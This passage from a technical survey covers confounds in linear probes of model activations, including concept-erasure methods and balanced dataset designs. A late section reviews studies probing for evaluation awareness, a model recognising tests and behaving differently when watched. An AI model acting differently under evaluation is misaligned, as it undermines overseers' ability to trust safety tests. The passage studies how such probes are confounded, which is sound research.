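Conditional probing can show a false gain if B measures the confound with error. Suppose the activations represent plausibility perfectly and contain nothing else about truth. Readers label the statements for plausibility and get 5% wrong at random. The labels then match truth for 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of statements and leave 0.584 bits of uncertainty about truth. With the activations, the second probe can recover the correct plausibility of every statement, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.469 bits. The activations appear to add 0.115 bits about truth, although they only correct mistakes in the plausibility labels. An error rate of 1% produces a false gain of 0.025 bits, and a rate of 10% produces 0.211 bits.

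Collecting more statements doesn't help. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they used people's noisy ratings of the heat, a statistically significant link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make such false positives more likely because they make it easier to detect the part of the confound that the measurement missed. Probing studies often use thousands of examples, so a statistically significant gain is weak evidence unless B is accurate.

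Researchers can correct for the error if they know how often it occurs. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, shows how to recover the correct counts from the mislabelled ones. With 5% of labels wrong, the 500 true statements split into 430 labelled plausible and 70 labelled implausible. The corrected number of true and plausible statements is

(0.95 × 430 − 0.05 × 70) / 0.90 = 450

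which matches the original table. Correcting the other counts the same way brings the baseline's uncertainty back to 0.469 bits, and the false gain disappears. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) describes a similar correction for labels that come from a text classifier, so it could also apply to automated plausibility ratings.

This simple version assumes that the errors depend only on a statement's real plausibility. That may not hold if readers rate a surprising fact as plausible because they know it is true. The researcher also needs a reliable error rate, for example from rechecking a sample of the labels. Pearl warns that a wrong error rate biases the result and that the correction makes estimates more variable.

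### A confound probe that has absorbed the target

Using a probe's output as B can also hide a real gain. A probe trained to detect plausibility gives some weight to truth for the same reason that a truth probe gives weight to plausibility. On the four points from the previous section, with a penalty of λ = 0.1, its score is about n + ½t, where n is plausibility and t is truth.

In that example the activations represent truth perfectly, so they should remove all 0.469 bits of uncertainty that plausibility leaves. But a linear probe given the score n + ½t as its baseline already uses the information about truth in that score, which leaves only 0.246 bits of uncertainty. The measured gain from adding the activations is therefore 0.246 bits, a little over half the real gain. A more flexible probe would show no gain, because n + ½t has a different value for each of the four combinations of n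 and t and so determines the truth exactly.

Passing on only the probe's classification, plausible or implausible, would solve the problem here, since n + ½t always has the same sign as n. But real probes make mistakes, and these can create the false gain described above. A confound probe can both give weight to truth and make mistakes. These faults push the measured gain in opposite directions, so it may be too high or too low. It is safer to train the confound probe on data in which truth and plausibility are uncorrelated, so that giving weight to truth does not improve its predictions.

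### Surface features as a floor

Researchers often have no label for the confound, or suspect several confounds at once. They can then measure how well the input text predicts the target without using the network.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this level the floor and computed it for several well-known probing results. For language models, the floor came from classifiers or regressions that saw only short sequences of letters or words. R² is the share of variation in a quantity that a prediction explains:

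| Target | Surface features alone | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The truth result is strong because the surface classifier performs at chance on the translations. On held-out number comparisons, the same classifier scored 97% to 99%, because the wording of the numbers largely determines the answer. A probe's high score on those comparisons is therefore poor evidence that it detects truth.

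The table compares each probe with a separate surface classifier, so the results are easier to interpret when the probe is clearly ahead. A clear lead implies a conditional gain if the surface classifier is good. When the probe only matches the surface classifier, as it does for user attributes, the activations may or may not add something. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which used probes to identify types of reasoning step, the probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models, but the text-only classifier was slightly better at recognising steps that break a problem into parts. Only a probe given both the text and the activations could show whether the activations add anything for those steps.

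Queries with misleading wording are a harder test for the text-only classifier. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a user's request requires, such as looking up current information or changing something in an external system. One test question asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, but the question itself gave the number. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes' joint accuracy was 20 to 24 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier using words, letters or a separate sentence-embedding model.

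Garg also measured the conditional gain for the board game Othello. The network was given only a list of moves, and the probes predicted the contents of each square. The baseline recorded who had placed a disc where but ignored later colour changes. When the labels were black, white and empty, the baseline was right for 76.8% of squares, and adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 points. A linear probe could therefore recover the effect of the colour changes, but only with the second set of labels.

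The size of a surface baseline can distort the result too. Braun, whose protocol looks for test questions that a model has seen in training, simulated cases with no contamination. A test based on the probe's largest lead over the baseline raised a false alarm in 3% of these cases when the baseline had 96 features, and in 99% when it had 1,200. More features are harder to fit with the same number of examples, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the activations looked better by comparison.

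Braun tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out the surface baseline because it is the same for every layer. A second set of comparisons, between texts the model had not seen, then estimates how surface differences alone would affect the pattern. In audits of real models, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in that estimate. The protocol found no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean.

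### How much could the activations have added?

The conditional gain cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once B is known. This limit is 0.469 bits when plausibility matches truth for 90% of statements, and 0.081 bits when it matches for 99%. Researchers who compare gains across datasets therefore need to know each dataset's limit.

Garg estimates this room, called headroom, by subtracting the floor from a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input. One experiment used small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. The transformers received each study's result and sampling error, but had to infer how much the studies' true effects differed. Garg probed for the total statistical weight that the studies should receive, using the sampling errors as the baseline. On a new set of noisier studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 in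 R². The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the noisier data contained less information about the target. The activations captured about 95% of the headroom both times, so the drop in gain doesn't show that the transformers' representations became much worse.

Sometimes the activations cannot add anything to the confound. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studied sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The target was the "belief state", the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, and the confound was the probability of each possible next token. Across 40 processes, the probes' advantage over the next-token baseline tracked the advantage that theory predicts. In a process called Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. The gain was therefore necessarily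 zero, and linear probes could not be used to determine whether the network represented the belief state or only its next-token predictions.

### Why a gain does not provide a detector

Conditional probing gives a number for a dataset, but it does not identify a direction that detects the target by itself. Suppose the only useful value in the activations is the sum m = t + n, where truth t and plausibility n are again coded as +1 or −1. A probe that also receives plausibility can calculate m − n = t and classify every statement correctly, so the conditional gain is the full 0.469 bits.

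Without the plausibility label, the probe has only m, which is 2 for true, plausible statements, −2 for false, implausible ones, and 0 for every conflict case. It therefore cannot distinguish plausible falsehoods from implausible truths. Using the conditional probe as a monitor would require a plausibility rating for every new statement. Removing that input from the trained probe would leave a score that depends equally on truth and plausibility.

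## How does removing the confound from the activations work, and when does it fail?

Instead of giving the truth probe plausibility as an input, one can remove plausibility from the activations before training the probe. Researchers use phrases such as "regressing out the confound" for at least four different operations, which can leave different information behind:

| Operation | Formula | Needs the confound's label for new statements? |
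|---|---|---|
| Residualising the activations | h′ = h − βn, with β = Cov(h, n) / Var(n) | Yes |
| Erasing the confound with a fixed map (LEACE) | h′ = h − (w·(h − μ) / w·δ) δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ | No |
| Projecting out a confound probe's direction v | h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v | No |
| Residualising a probe's scores | s′ = s − bn, with b = Cov(s, n) / Var(n) | Yes |

h is the activation vector and μ is its average. Truth t and plausibility n are each +1 or −1, and both average zero in the example of 1,000 statements.

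Residualising shifts the activations of all plausible statements by one amount and those of all implausible statements by the opposite amount, so both groups end up with the same average.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, proved that this is the smallest edit, measured by mean squared distance, that leaves zero covariance with the label. Uncorrelated quantities behave like perpendicular vectors, so the nearest quantity uncorrelated with n is a perpendicular projection, which least-squares regression computes. EleutherAI calls the method Oracle LEACE because someone has to supply the correct label for every statement.

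LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does without those labels once it has been fitted. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, looked for the fixed linear map that removes the covariance while changing the activations as little as possible. Their solution is

h′ = h − W⁺ Π W (h − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Π keeps only the directions that correlate with the confound after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a confound with two values, this simplifies to the formula in the table, where δ is the difference between the two groups' average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE in effect estimates plausibility with a least-squares probe, whose direction is w, then moves the activations along δ to cancel that estimate.

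Projecting out a probe's direction v means measuring an activation's component along v, then subtracting that component along the same direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this, training a new confound probe after each projection until no linear probe can predict the confound.

Residualising the scores doesn't change the activations, but for a linear probe with fixed weights, it gives the same scores, apart from a constant, as applying the probe to residualised activations. The two methods differ only if the researcher refits the probe after editing the activations.

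### What zero covariance guarantees

Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- Every number in the activations has zero covariance with the confound.
- The groups that the confound defines have the same average activations.
- No linear predictor of the confound has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.

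The second condition implies the third because any linear score then has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a group with the group's average never raises the average loss. Because both groups have the same average, this replacement gives a constant guess, which therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the groups' average activations differ, logistic regression can lower its loss below that of a constant guess by putting a small weight on the difference.

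### What survives in the running example

In the simplest version of the example, the activations are the two numbers (t, n), for truth and plausibility. These agree for 90% of statements, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Regressing the activations on plausibility gives the coefficients β = (0.8, 1), and residualising leaves (t − 0.8n, 0). LEACE gives the same result here because the activations contain plausibility exactly.

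| Statement | Share | Truth before | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plausible | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| True, implausible | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| False, plausible | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| False, implausible | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The variance falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. The conflict cases make up only a tenth of the statements but contribute 0.324 of this, or 90%. Errors in the plausibility labels therefore have a large effect. If 5% of these labels are wrong at random, then in every 1,000 statements about 45 agreeing ones will look like conflict cases, alongside 95 real ones.

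Truth is still perfectly decodable in the table, since every true statement has a positive value. But the agreeing statements are now close to zero, where noise can easily change the sign. Suppose the network represents truth with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Before residualising, a probe on this representation has an accuracy of 84% and an AUROC of 0.92. Afterwards, these fall to 62% and 0.67, although the network still represents truth just as well.

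A weak result after residualising is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain nothing about truth beyond plausibility. Comparing true and false statements of equal plausibility is more informative. Residualising shifts the activations of equally plausible statements by the same amount, so the AUROC within each plausibility group is still 0.92.

The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy, as the table also shows. The surviving number averages zero for both plausible and implausible statements, so logistic regression trained to predict plausibility from it gives a constant answer. But guessing "plausible" whenever the number is positive is right 90% of the time, because the number is positive for true statements and 90% of those are plausible. This rule is wrong on the conflict cases, where the number is nine times as large, and convex losses penalise large errors heavily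 enough to cancel the gain from the correct guesses.

LEACE doesn't need labels at test time, but it preserves less information about truth than residualising does when the activations represent plausibility imprecisely. Suppose the second number is n plus noise with a variance of 1. Residualising with the true plausibility labels still leaves t − 0.8n, which has a correlation of 0.60 with truth. LEACE can only use the noisy estimate of n, and what it leaves has a correlation of 0.36 with truth.

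### Projecting out a probe's direction

INLP has a more basic problem because it relies on a confound probe, which can also pick up truth. The plausibility probe in the previous section had a score of about n + ½t. Projecting out its direction changes the first number from t to 0.8t − 0.4n. A fixed truth classifier that uses only this number now depends on plausibility, which it previously ignored.

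The projection has not removed plausibility either. The remaining activations are a multiple of t − ½n, which averages 0.3 for plausible statements and −0.3 for implausible ones, so a new probe can still predict plausibility. INLP then projects out a second direction. Since the activations had only two dimensions, this removes everything, including the information about truth.

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues proves this more generally, under the conditions in which a widest-margin confound probe gives weight to the target:

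- If the probe uses both concepts, the first projection mixes their features, and later projections cannot undo the mixing.
- If the probe uses only the target's features, the first projection damages those and leaves the confound intact.
- Each further projection shortens the activation vectors as long as the new probe adds a new direction in which they are not already zero. After enough steps, INLP can reduce them to zero.

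Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the confound. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. One classifier detected number words in synthetic sentences, with sentence length as the confound. The others used real text and predicted whether one sentence contradicts another (with negation words as the confound), whether a tweet mentions another user (with gender as the confound), and whether a tweet is positive (with race as the confound). The share of examples on which the task and confound labels agreed ranged from 50% to 99%.

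On the synthetic sentences, INLP eventually reduced the task classifier to 50% accuracy at every level of agreement, and did so sooner when agreement was higher. The contradiction classifier also fell to chance, except when the labels were uncorrelated. On both sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping early does not reliably solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the synthetic sentences, accuracy first dropped at the seventh projection. At that point, changing only the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 0.25, a larger shift than before INLP began.

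LEACE avoids repeated projections by calculating the necessary edit directly. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on BERT, a language model from 2018, with 18 part-of-speech tags as the concept to erase. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left enough information for a probe to predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

LEACE also did limited damage when it was used to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised a profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

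### Preserving the target's covariance

LEACE makes the smallest possible edit, but it has no information about which concept the researcher wants to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add that information in a method now known as SPLINCE. It finds the matrix A that changes the activations least while meeting two constraints:

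A Cov(h, n) = 0 and A Cov(h, t) = Cov(h, t)

The first constraint removes the activations' covariance with plausibility, and the second leaves their covariance with truth unchanged. Both constraints can be met only if the two covariances do not point in the same direction.

In the running example, SPLINCE multiplies the remaining number, t − 0.8n, by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. This puts agreeing statements 0.56 from zero and conflict cases 5 from zero. The rescaling restores the covariance with truth to 1, but it recovers none of the lost information, and conflict cases still account for 90% of the variance.

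Holstege and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if the researcher refits a linear probe without regularisation and the fit has a unique solution. This is because the new probe can compensate for any rescaling. The choice of eraser matters if the probe penalises large weights or if its weights are fixed.

In experiments with regularised classifiers, SPLINCE did better than LEACE when the task and the erased concept were strongly correlated. Both methods were also used to edit the final layer of Llama models, to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before editing, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so preserving the covariance made this model rely more on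 factual gender than it had before. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE.

Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when keeping the covariance helps, and they report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

Another approach separates the concepts before erasing one of them. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measured interference, which is how much erasing one concept with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to recover another. In the running example, a least-squares probe explains all of the variation in truth before the erasure and 36% after it, so the interference is 64%. They trained a transformation to reduce interference before applying existing erasers. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average, while the erased concept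 remained about as easy to recover.

### What remains within subgroups

Removing the activations' covariance with plausibility across all statements does not remove it among true statements, or among false ones. In the running example, true statements have a value of 0.2 if they are plausible and 1.8 if they are implausible. Anyone who knows that a statement is true can therefore read its plausibility from the activations even after erasure. A nonlinear classifier can recover plausibility perfectly without the truth label, because each of the four combinations of truth and plausibility has a different value.

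*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that such conditional leakage is unavoidable if the concepts are correlated and the erased activations still contain linear information about the target. A score that depends on truth alone has a higher average for plausible statements, because they are more often true. But zero covariance with plausibility requires plausible and implausible statements to have the same average score. The erased score can only meet this requirement if it differs between plausible and implausible statements with the same truth value. SPLINCE also requires zero covariance with the confound, so it cannot avoid the leakage either.

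He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung and the confound was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The activations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung (linear probe) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
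| Detecting a tube from the activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The tube detectors in the last two rows were the better of logistic regression and a small neural network. The comparison among images with the same diagnosis shows that, after LEACE, the activations still revealed something about tubes beyond the diagnosis. For logistic regression, the figure for this comparison was 0.606, down from 0.822. Two other results suggested that the activations revealed nothing more. A linear tube probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the 0.804 on new images was lower than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives.

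TC-LEACE is an alternative to LEACE that removes the average difference due to the confound within each class of the target. In the running example, plausible and implausible statements with the same truth value differ only in n. Removing that difference leaves truth intact, whereas LEACE leaves t − 0.8n. The result is closer to what a researcher wants from a truth probe, although it still correlates with plausibility because truth does.

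Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both concepts and enough conflict cases to estimate the difference within each class. The X-rays used for fitting included only about 100 with a tube but no collapsed lung. Among images with the same diagnosis, logistic regression detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.624 versus 0.606).

The advantage also depends on a strong correlation. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated. The loss that TC-LEACE is designed to prevent was lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

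Linear erasure also left a lot of nonlinear information in the activations for the facial data. After LEACE, logistic regression detected the erased attribute in new images with average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model that produced the activations. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

### Fitting the removal inside each training fold

Researchers in brain imaging studied these problems earlier, because they also train classifiers on many correlated measurements. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confound. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. When they residualised the whole dataset before splitting it, accuracy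 fell significantly below chance in some analyses.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Residualising makes the products of each feature and the confound sum to zero over the whole dataset. If these products average +0.01 in the 800 training examples, they must average −0.04 in the 200 test examples. Any pattern a classifier learns from the covariance left in the training set is then reversed in the test set. A classifier for the target can also learn such patterns when the target is strongly correlated with the confound, as gender is with brain size.

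Snoek and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they fitted the regression within each training fold. For a probe, the procedure is:

1. Split the statements into training and test sets.
2. Estimate β from the training set only.
3. Subtract βn from the activations in both sets, with each statement's own label n.
4. Train the probe on the training set and evaluate it on the test set.

The same applies to the averages and covariances that LEACE uses. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also compared the two procedures by predicting sex from brain activity, with brain size and age as confounds. Fitting within the folds gave estimates closer to the performance on new data, but the results were mixed when the new data came from a different dataset with a different distribution of confounds.

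With this procedure, the covariance on the test set is no longer exactly zero. He and colleagues show that the error grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples used to fit the eraser, which is a concern when activations have thousands of dimensions.

### How removal can add information

Residualising uses the confound's label to edit each example, so the edit can reveal the label. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers and averages 3.02 in one group and 2.98 in a second group of equal size. Residualising shifts the first group by −0.02 and the second by +0.02, so every value now ends in .98 in the first group and .02 in the second. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a decision tree can use it to separate the groups because it splits the data at several thresholds.

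Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, demonstrated the effect on bank customer data. They predicted whether a customer would subscribe to a deposit and, as an extreme test, used the answer itself as the confound. A small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after they removed the confound, although removing it should have made prediction harder. The edited features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

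Better performance after confound removal does not prove leakage, because removal can also uncover a real signal. Hamdan and colleagues therefore shuffled each feature across customers, which destroyed any real link with the answer. When they then removed the confound from the shuffled features, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.99, and this improvement could only have come from the removal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* infers leakage from better performance after removal, which is weaker evidence without such a test.

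Ordinary shuffling can miss leakage that depends on how a feature is distributed within each group. In a simulation with no direct link between feature and target, removing the confound raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffling within each group revealed this leakage, but ordinary shuffling did not.

When Hamdan and colleagues removed the answer as a confound on ten benchmark datasets, decision trees improved on eight, and random forests and neural networks improved on seven each. Logistic regression got worse, as it should when the answer is removed. With weaker simulated confounds, they saw possible leakage in random forests on five of the ten datasets.

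EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can also add information about the label to the data. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained on the edited data were often better at predicting the erased concept than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information in this way because it applies the same function to every example without using the label.

He and colleagues found the problem in activations as well. They tested an existing method for medical images that regresses the activations on the confound's label. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, this raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting a tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original activations. Linear probes are therefore the safer choice after residualising on labels.

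### Removing a confound without labels

Some truth probes are trained without truth labels, using pairs of texts that affirm and deny the same statement. Training looks for a direction that gives the two texts opposite values. That direction may track a prominent but irrelevant feature instead of truth, such as an opinion mentioned in the prompt.

Cluster-Norm, which Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, groups similar activations into clusters. It then subtracts each cluster's average from its activations and rescales them before the probe is trained. Subtracting the averages is the same calculation as residualising on cluster membership. Because the clusters come from the activations themselves, nobody has to label the confound or know what it is.

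The correlation between the concepts causes the same difficulty as before. If the clusters separate plausible statements from implausible ones, subtracting each cluster's average turns t into t − 0.8n. If they separate true statements from false ones, this removes the average difference that the truth probe is meant to find.

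## How can a dataset be built in which the two concepts come apart?

Residualising and erasure change the activations but leave the data as they are, so they depend on whatever conflict cases the data happen to contain. Researchers can instead change the data, so that a probe gains nothing from detecting plausibility. For the 1,000 statements of the running example, the main designs look like this:

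| Design | True, plausible | True, implausible | False, plausible | False, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Constant plausibility | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Matched | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Balanced factorial | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 |

### Holding the confound constant, matching and reweighting

The simplest design keeps only plausible statements. Just 50 of these are false, so a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements can have at most 100. They all have the same plausibility rating, so the rating can't predict truth. But the probe is never trained or tested on implausible statements, so the results don't show how it would classify them. A yes-or-no rating also hides differences of degree, and if the true statements are still slightly more plausible than the false ones, some of the confound remains.

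Matching pairs each true statement with a false one of the same plausibility and discards the rest. The rarest combinations of truth and plausibility have 50 statements each, so matching leaves 50 for each of the four combinations, or 200 in total. The discarded statements may also not be random. Snoek and colleagues found that matching by discarding examples made classifiers look better than they should, and used simulations to trace this to the loss of hard-to-classify examples.

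Reweighting keeps all 1,000 statements but gives each one where the concepts agree a ninth of the weight of one where they conflict, so every combination of labels has a total weight of 50. The effective sample size is then 360, using the usual formula (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). When the training data are separable, as they often are with thousands of dimensions, reweighting doesn't move the widest-margin boundary, so it needs a regularization penalty or early stopping to have a lasting effect.

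In high dimensions, a probe can also memorise the conflict cases if there are too few of them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated 1,000 examples in which target and confound agreed 90% of the time and the confound varied on a scale five times larger. A feature five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so a probe that keeps its weights small relies more on the confound. The probe classified most examples by the confound and fitted the conflict cases using irrelevant noise features. Whitening, the rescaling that LEACE applies before removing a concept, made accuracy on balanced test data nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

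### Factorial designs and minimal pairs

A factorial design contains every combination of the two concepts, ideally in equal numbers, so that plausibility no longer predicts truth. The main difficulty is finding enough statements that are plausible but false or implausible but true. A balanced set of 1,000 statements needs 500 of these, and if they make up 10% of natural statements, a researcher has to label about 5,000 to find them. Each further yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations.

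A balanced dataset can become unbalanced when the researcher splits it. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones, the probe learns that "India" suggests truth and is then more likely to misjudge the two false statements left for testing. NIMH's *MVPA 6*, a set of slides on decoding brain activity, gives an extreme example in which condition A comes before B in one half of an experiment and after it in the other. A classifier that learns the order from one half gets the other half wrong, so its accuracy falls below chance. Researchers can avoid this by balancing each fold separately.

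A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only in the target concept. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" differ in truth, but both sound plausible. Many obvious edits change more than the target concept. Replacing "Canberra" with "Nairobi" would make the sentence implausible as well as false.

Language models can write such pairs cheaply, but their edits often follow a pattern. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) asked models to rewrite texts in several languages so that their labels changed, and found that the models often just inserted "not" and that some rewrites contradicted themselves. If every false statement is a true one with "not" added, a probe can succeed by detecting negation. Researchers can correct this by also negating false statements to make true ones, such as "Oslo is not in Venezuela".

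### Conflict cases for testing and reversed correlations

When there are too few conflict cases for training, researchers can keep them all for the test. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for photographs of faces. Gender predicts whether a person is blond in 98% of the training images, while the test set has equal numbers of every combination of gender and hair color. The balanced test set shows whether a classifier relies on gender but doesn't train the classifier to ignore it. Small test sets also give imprecise results. An accuracy of 90% on 50 statements of one kind has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

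A second dataset can reverse the correlation. In the reversed set in the table, plausible statements are mostly false, so difference of means gives plausibility −0.8 times the weight of truth, compared with +0.8 in the original set. A probe trained only on the reversed set is as confounded as the original probe, but comparing the two is useful because they agree on new statements if both follow truth and disagree if both follow plausibility. Pooling the two datasets gives a balanced factorial design with 500 statements of each kind. Jayabahu's mixed probe works the same way, since it is trained on both ally and rival conversations. Researchers create similar conflicts by swapping a sentence's subject and object when they study syntax, and by asking questions that call for opposite answers when they study lie detection.

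### Detecting a test or detecting its format

Several groups have trained probes to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently when tested would make safety evaluations unreliable. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so the probe may be detecting the layout instead.

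Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two concepts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One probe learned from the usual contrast, which is the first and third rows below. Another learned from all four kinds of prompt. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Context and format | Source of prompts | Usual training | Training on all four |
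|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (knowledge, science and maths questions) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | First turns from MuTual, a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the four kinds weighted equally, the usual probe's answers matched the format 98% of the time and the context 51% of the time. The results were nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

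Devbunova also controlled for length, since the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages 113. Devbunova sampled messages to match the questions' lengths across 30 bins, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. To test whether writing style mattered, Devbunova had a language model rewrite user messages in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The probe classified almost none of the rewritten messages as evaluation.

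The rewriting introduced its own confound, which hid part of the format effect. The rewriting model had filled in answers in some of the messages it rewrote as test questions. The usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

The success of the probe trained on all four kinds is harder to interpret. All of its deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, rewritten or not, and none of its evaluation prompts did, so it could have learned to recognise typical ShareGPT content. The MuTual prompts are also a weak stand-in for casual evaluation, because the opening line of a dialogue may contain no sign that it belongs to a test. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. The experiment is strong evidence that the usual probe detected format,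 but much weaker evidence that the probe trained on all four kinds detected evaluation in general.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 minimal pairs of prompts that share a task but differ in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a direction. In six models, this direction separated benchmark prompts from user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Using minimal pairs makes the direction less likely to encode style or length. But the benchmark prompts and user messages also differed in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, so the AUROC may partly reflect those differences.

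### Adding questions that a model should know but doesn't

Researchers train probes to predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. Some question sets mix well-known older facts with events that happened after the model's training data ends. The model gets most questions about the older facts right and most of those about the newer events wrong, so a probe can predict correctness by recognising a recent year in the question.

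*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions built to separate the two concepts. It adds obscure questions from before the cutoff, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer (Rod Steiger) was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. The model correctly answered 62.2% of the 143 well-known older questions, 33.3% of the 153 obscure ones and 19.5% of the 488 newer ones.

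Kazei then compared probes on the activations before the answer begins with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, year, length and domain. The figures show how far the probe's accuracy exceeded that of the best such classifier:

| Prediction | Questions | Probe's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | All | +2.4 |
| Correct or not | Before the cutoff | +3.0 |
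| Correct or not | Obscure, before the cutoff | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | All refused or wrong | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Refused or wrong, after the cutoff | +9.6 |

Little of the apparent correctness signal remained. The leads for correctness were within the variation between folds, and a small positive lead is expected by chance because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers. When Kazei repeated the analysis on random subsamples, the lead on the full set of questions persisted, but the leads within the older questions were consistent with zero.

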